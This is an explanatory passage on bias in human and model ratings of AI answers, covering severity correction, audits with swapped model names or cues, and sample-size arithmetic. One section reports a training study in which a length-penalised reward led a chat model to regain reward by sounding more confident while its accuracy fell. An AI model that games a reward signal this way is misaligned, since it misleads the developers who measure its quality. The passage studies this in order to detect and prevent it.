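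Correcting for rater severity usually assumes that a rater is equally harsh on everything. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) lists this as a weakness of existing methods, along with the assumption that severity stays constant during the work. An identity effect violates the first assumption, because a rater who dislikes hedges is harsh only on answers that hedge. Correcting for the rater's average severity doesn't remove that difference. In the summary data, raters' estimated severity varied between models, but a version of the method with a separate term for each model could not produce usable estimates.

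### When removing one bias strengthens another

Statistical correction can also adjust for style, as Arena's leaderboard does for length and formatting. Developers apply similar corrections to reward models before using them for training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that such corrections can push a chat model toward a different bias.

They trained a small Llama model with a public reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

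adjusted reward = r − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

Here r is the original reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The experiment compared no penalty (λ = 0) with λ = 4 and λ = 8, with four runs of each setting.

| Result after training | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
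| Accuracy on trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have thought the correction had worked.

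This happens because a reward model responds to several related features. Hedges add length, so a length penalty discourages them, and the reward model already scores confident-sounding answers higher. The chat model can therefore recover some of the lost reward by sounding more confident. But accuracy fell much further than confidence rose, so the penalty may also have harmed the answers in other ways.

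Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a collection can distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrects or moves the bias elsewhere, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The outcome depends on which new answers the chat model learns to write, which aren't in the collection. In the proof, the same corrected reward leads to different outcomes for different starting models.

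They also examined 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough evidence to show that the correction had removed the bias rather than shifted it elsewhere. They recommend that developers use the corrected reward to train a model, or to pick the best of several answers, with at least two different starting models, and then measure length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as well as correctness.

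The experiment used one small chat model and one reward model, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere. Still, a leaderboard that adjusts for length but not confidence could create the same incentive.

### An audit with swapped identities

A developer can measure the identity effect among its own raters by hiding test items in their ordinary work. To test labels, it can swap the model names for half the raters, as in the Queneau experiment, and make sure no rater sees the same pair twice. If the raters normally see no names, the developer should test cues instead.

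To test a cue, the developer writes two versions of an answer, such as a plain one and a confident one, and pairs each with the same competing answer. Before raters see them, separate checkers confirm that the two versions make the same claims. Some answers should contain planted errors and others none, so that the developer can tell whether confidence makes raters miss real errors or just report fewer errors overall. The developer should tell raters in their agreement that some items are tests, because swapped labels deceive them.

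The number of judgments depends on the smallest shift worth finding. For a test at the usual 5% threshold with an 80% chance of detecting a real shift from p₁ to p₂, each condition needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a shift as large as the one in the Queneau experiment, from 47.8% to 61.5%, takes about 200 independent judgments per condition (7.85 × 0.486 / 0.0188). A 4-point shift near 50% takes about 2,450 per condition, because the required number quadruples each time the shift halves.

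Judgments by the same person aren't independent, since some raters lean toward one kind of answer throughout. If each rater gives m judgments and the correlation between them is c, the developer needs 1 + (m − 1)c times as many judgments as if they were all independent. With five judgments per rater and a correlation of 0.1, that is 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4 times as many.

| Shift to detect | Independent judgments per condition | With five per rater | Raters per condition |
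|---|---|---|---|
| 47.8% to 61.5% (swapped labels on stories) | 203 | 285 | 57 |
| 50.4% to 40.5% (errors reported, hedged against confident tone) | 393 | 550 | 110 |
| 48% to 52% | 2,449 | 3,429 | 686 |

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and a developer should estimate it from past ratings. With 50 judgments per rater, the same correlation would multiply the number of judgments needed by 5.9, so adding raters helps more than giving each rater more items. Showing every rater both conditions, on different answers, would reduce that number by canceling out much of each rater's general leaning, but it would also make the purpose easier to guess.

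An audit that finds little or no shift could still have missed a substantial one, because with 203 judgments per condition the margin of error is almost 10 points either way. Opposite biases could also be canceling each other out, as they may have in the short-fiction experiment.

If a label has to stay visible, the developer can keep swapping it indefinitely and average the log-odds of the two conditions, as in the Queneau calculation. This doesn't work for an ordinary cue, because users will see the answer with its cue in place. For those cues, the developer can use the audit to measure the problem and check whether a new rubric or warning has reduced it.

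### A recommended order

The table starts with easy steps that prevent bias, followed by the audit and then the corrections, which can remove real quality differences along with the bias. It distinguishes between evidence from ratings of AI outputs and evidence from other fields.

| Step | Evidence from AI outputs | Evidence from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hide model names and the company's preferences | Strong for labels (stories, medical and relationship advice) | Mixed for remarks before rating (second-language speech) |
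| 2. Mix models at random and have raters share items | Shared items helped correct ratings of summaries | Mixed order reduced distortion in accent ratings |
| 3. Ask narrow questions with defined answers | No direct test | One school grading experiment, with wide margins |
| 4. Match raters to the subject and record claim checks before the overall score | Indirect (confident tone led people to report fewer errors) | Lawyers judging legal answers; no test of the order |
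| 5. Show a short warning to a random half of the raters | No direct test | Job interviews, with mixed results |
| 6. Audit with swapped labels or cues | Experiments with stories and planted errors used this design | Matched-guise research since 1960 |
| 7. Correct for severity, then publish scores with and without a style correction | Summaries and leaderboard votes | Decades of essay grading |
| 8. After training, check whether the model has picked up a different bias | One training experiment and a mathematical proof | None needed |

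When raters judge whether a message is offensive, explaining the user's dialect belongs with step 3, but rewriting belongs with step 6, as a test on a sample, until someone shows that it makes people's ratings more accurate.
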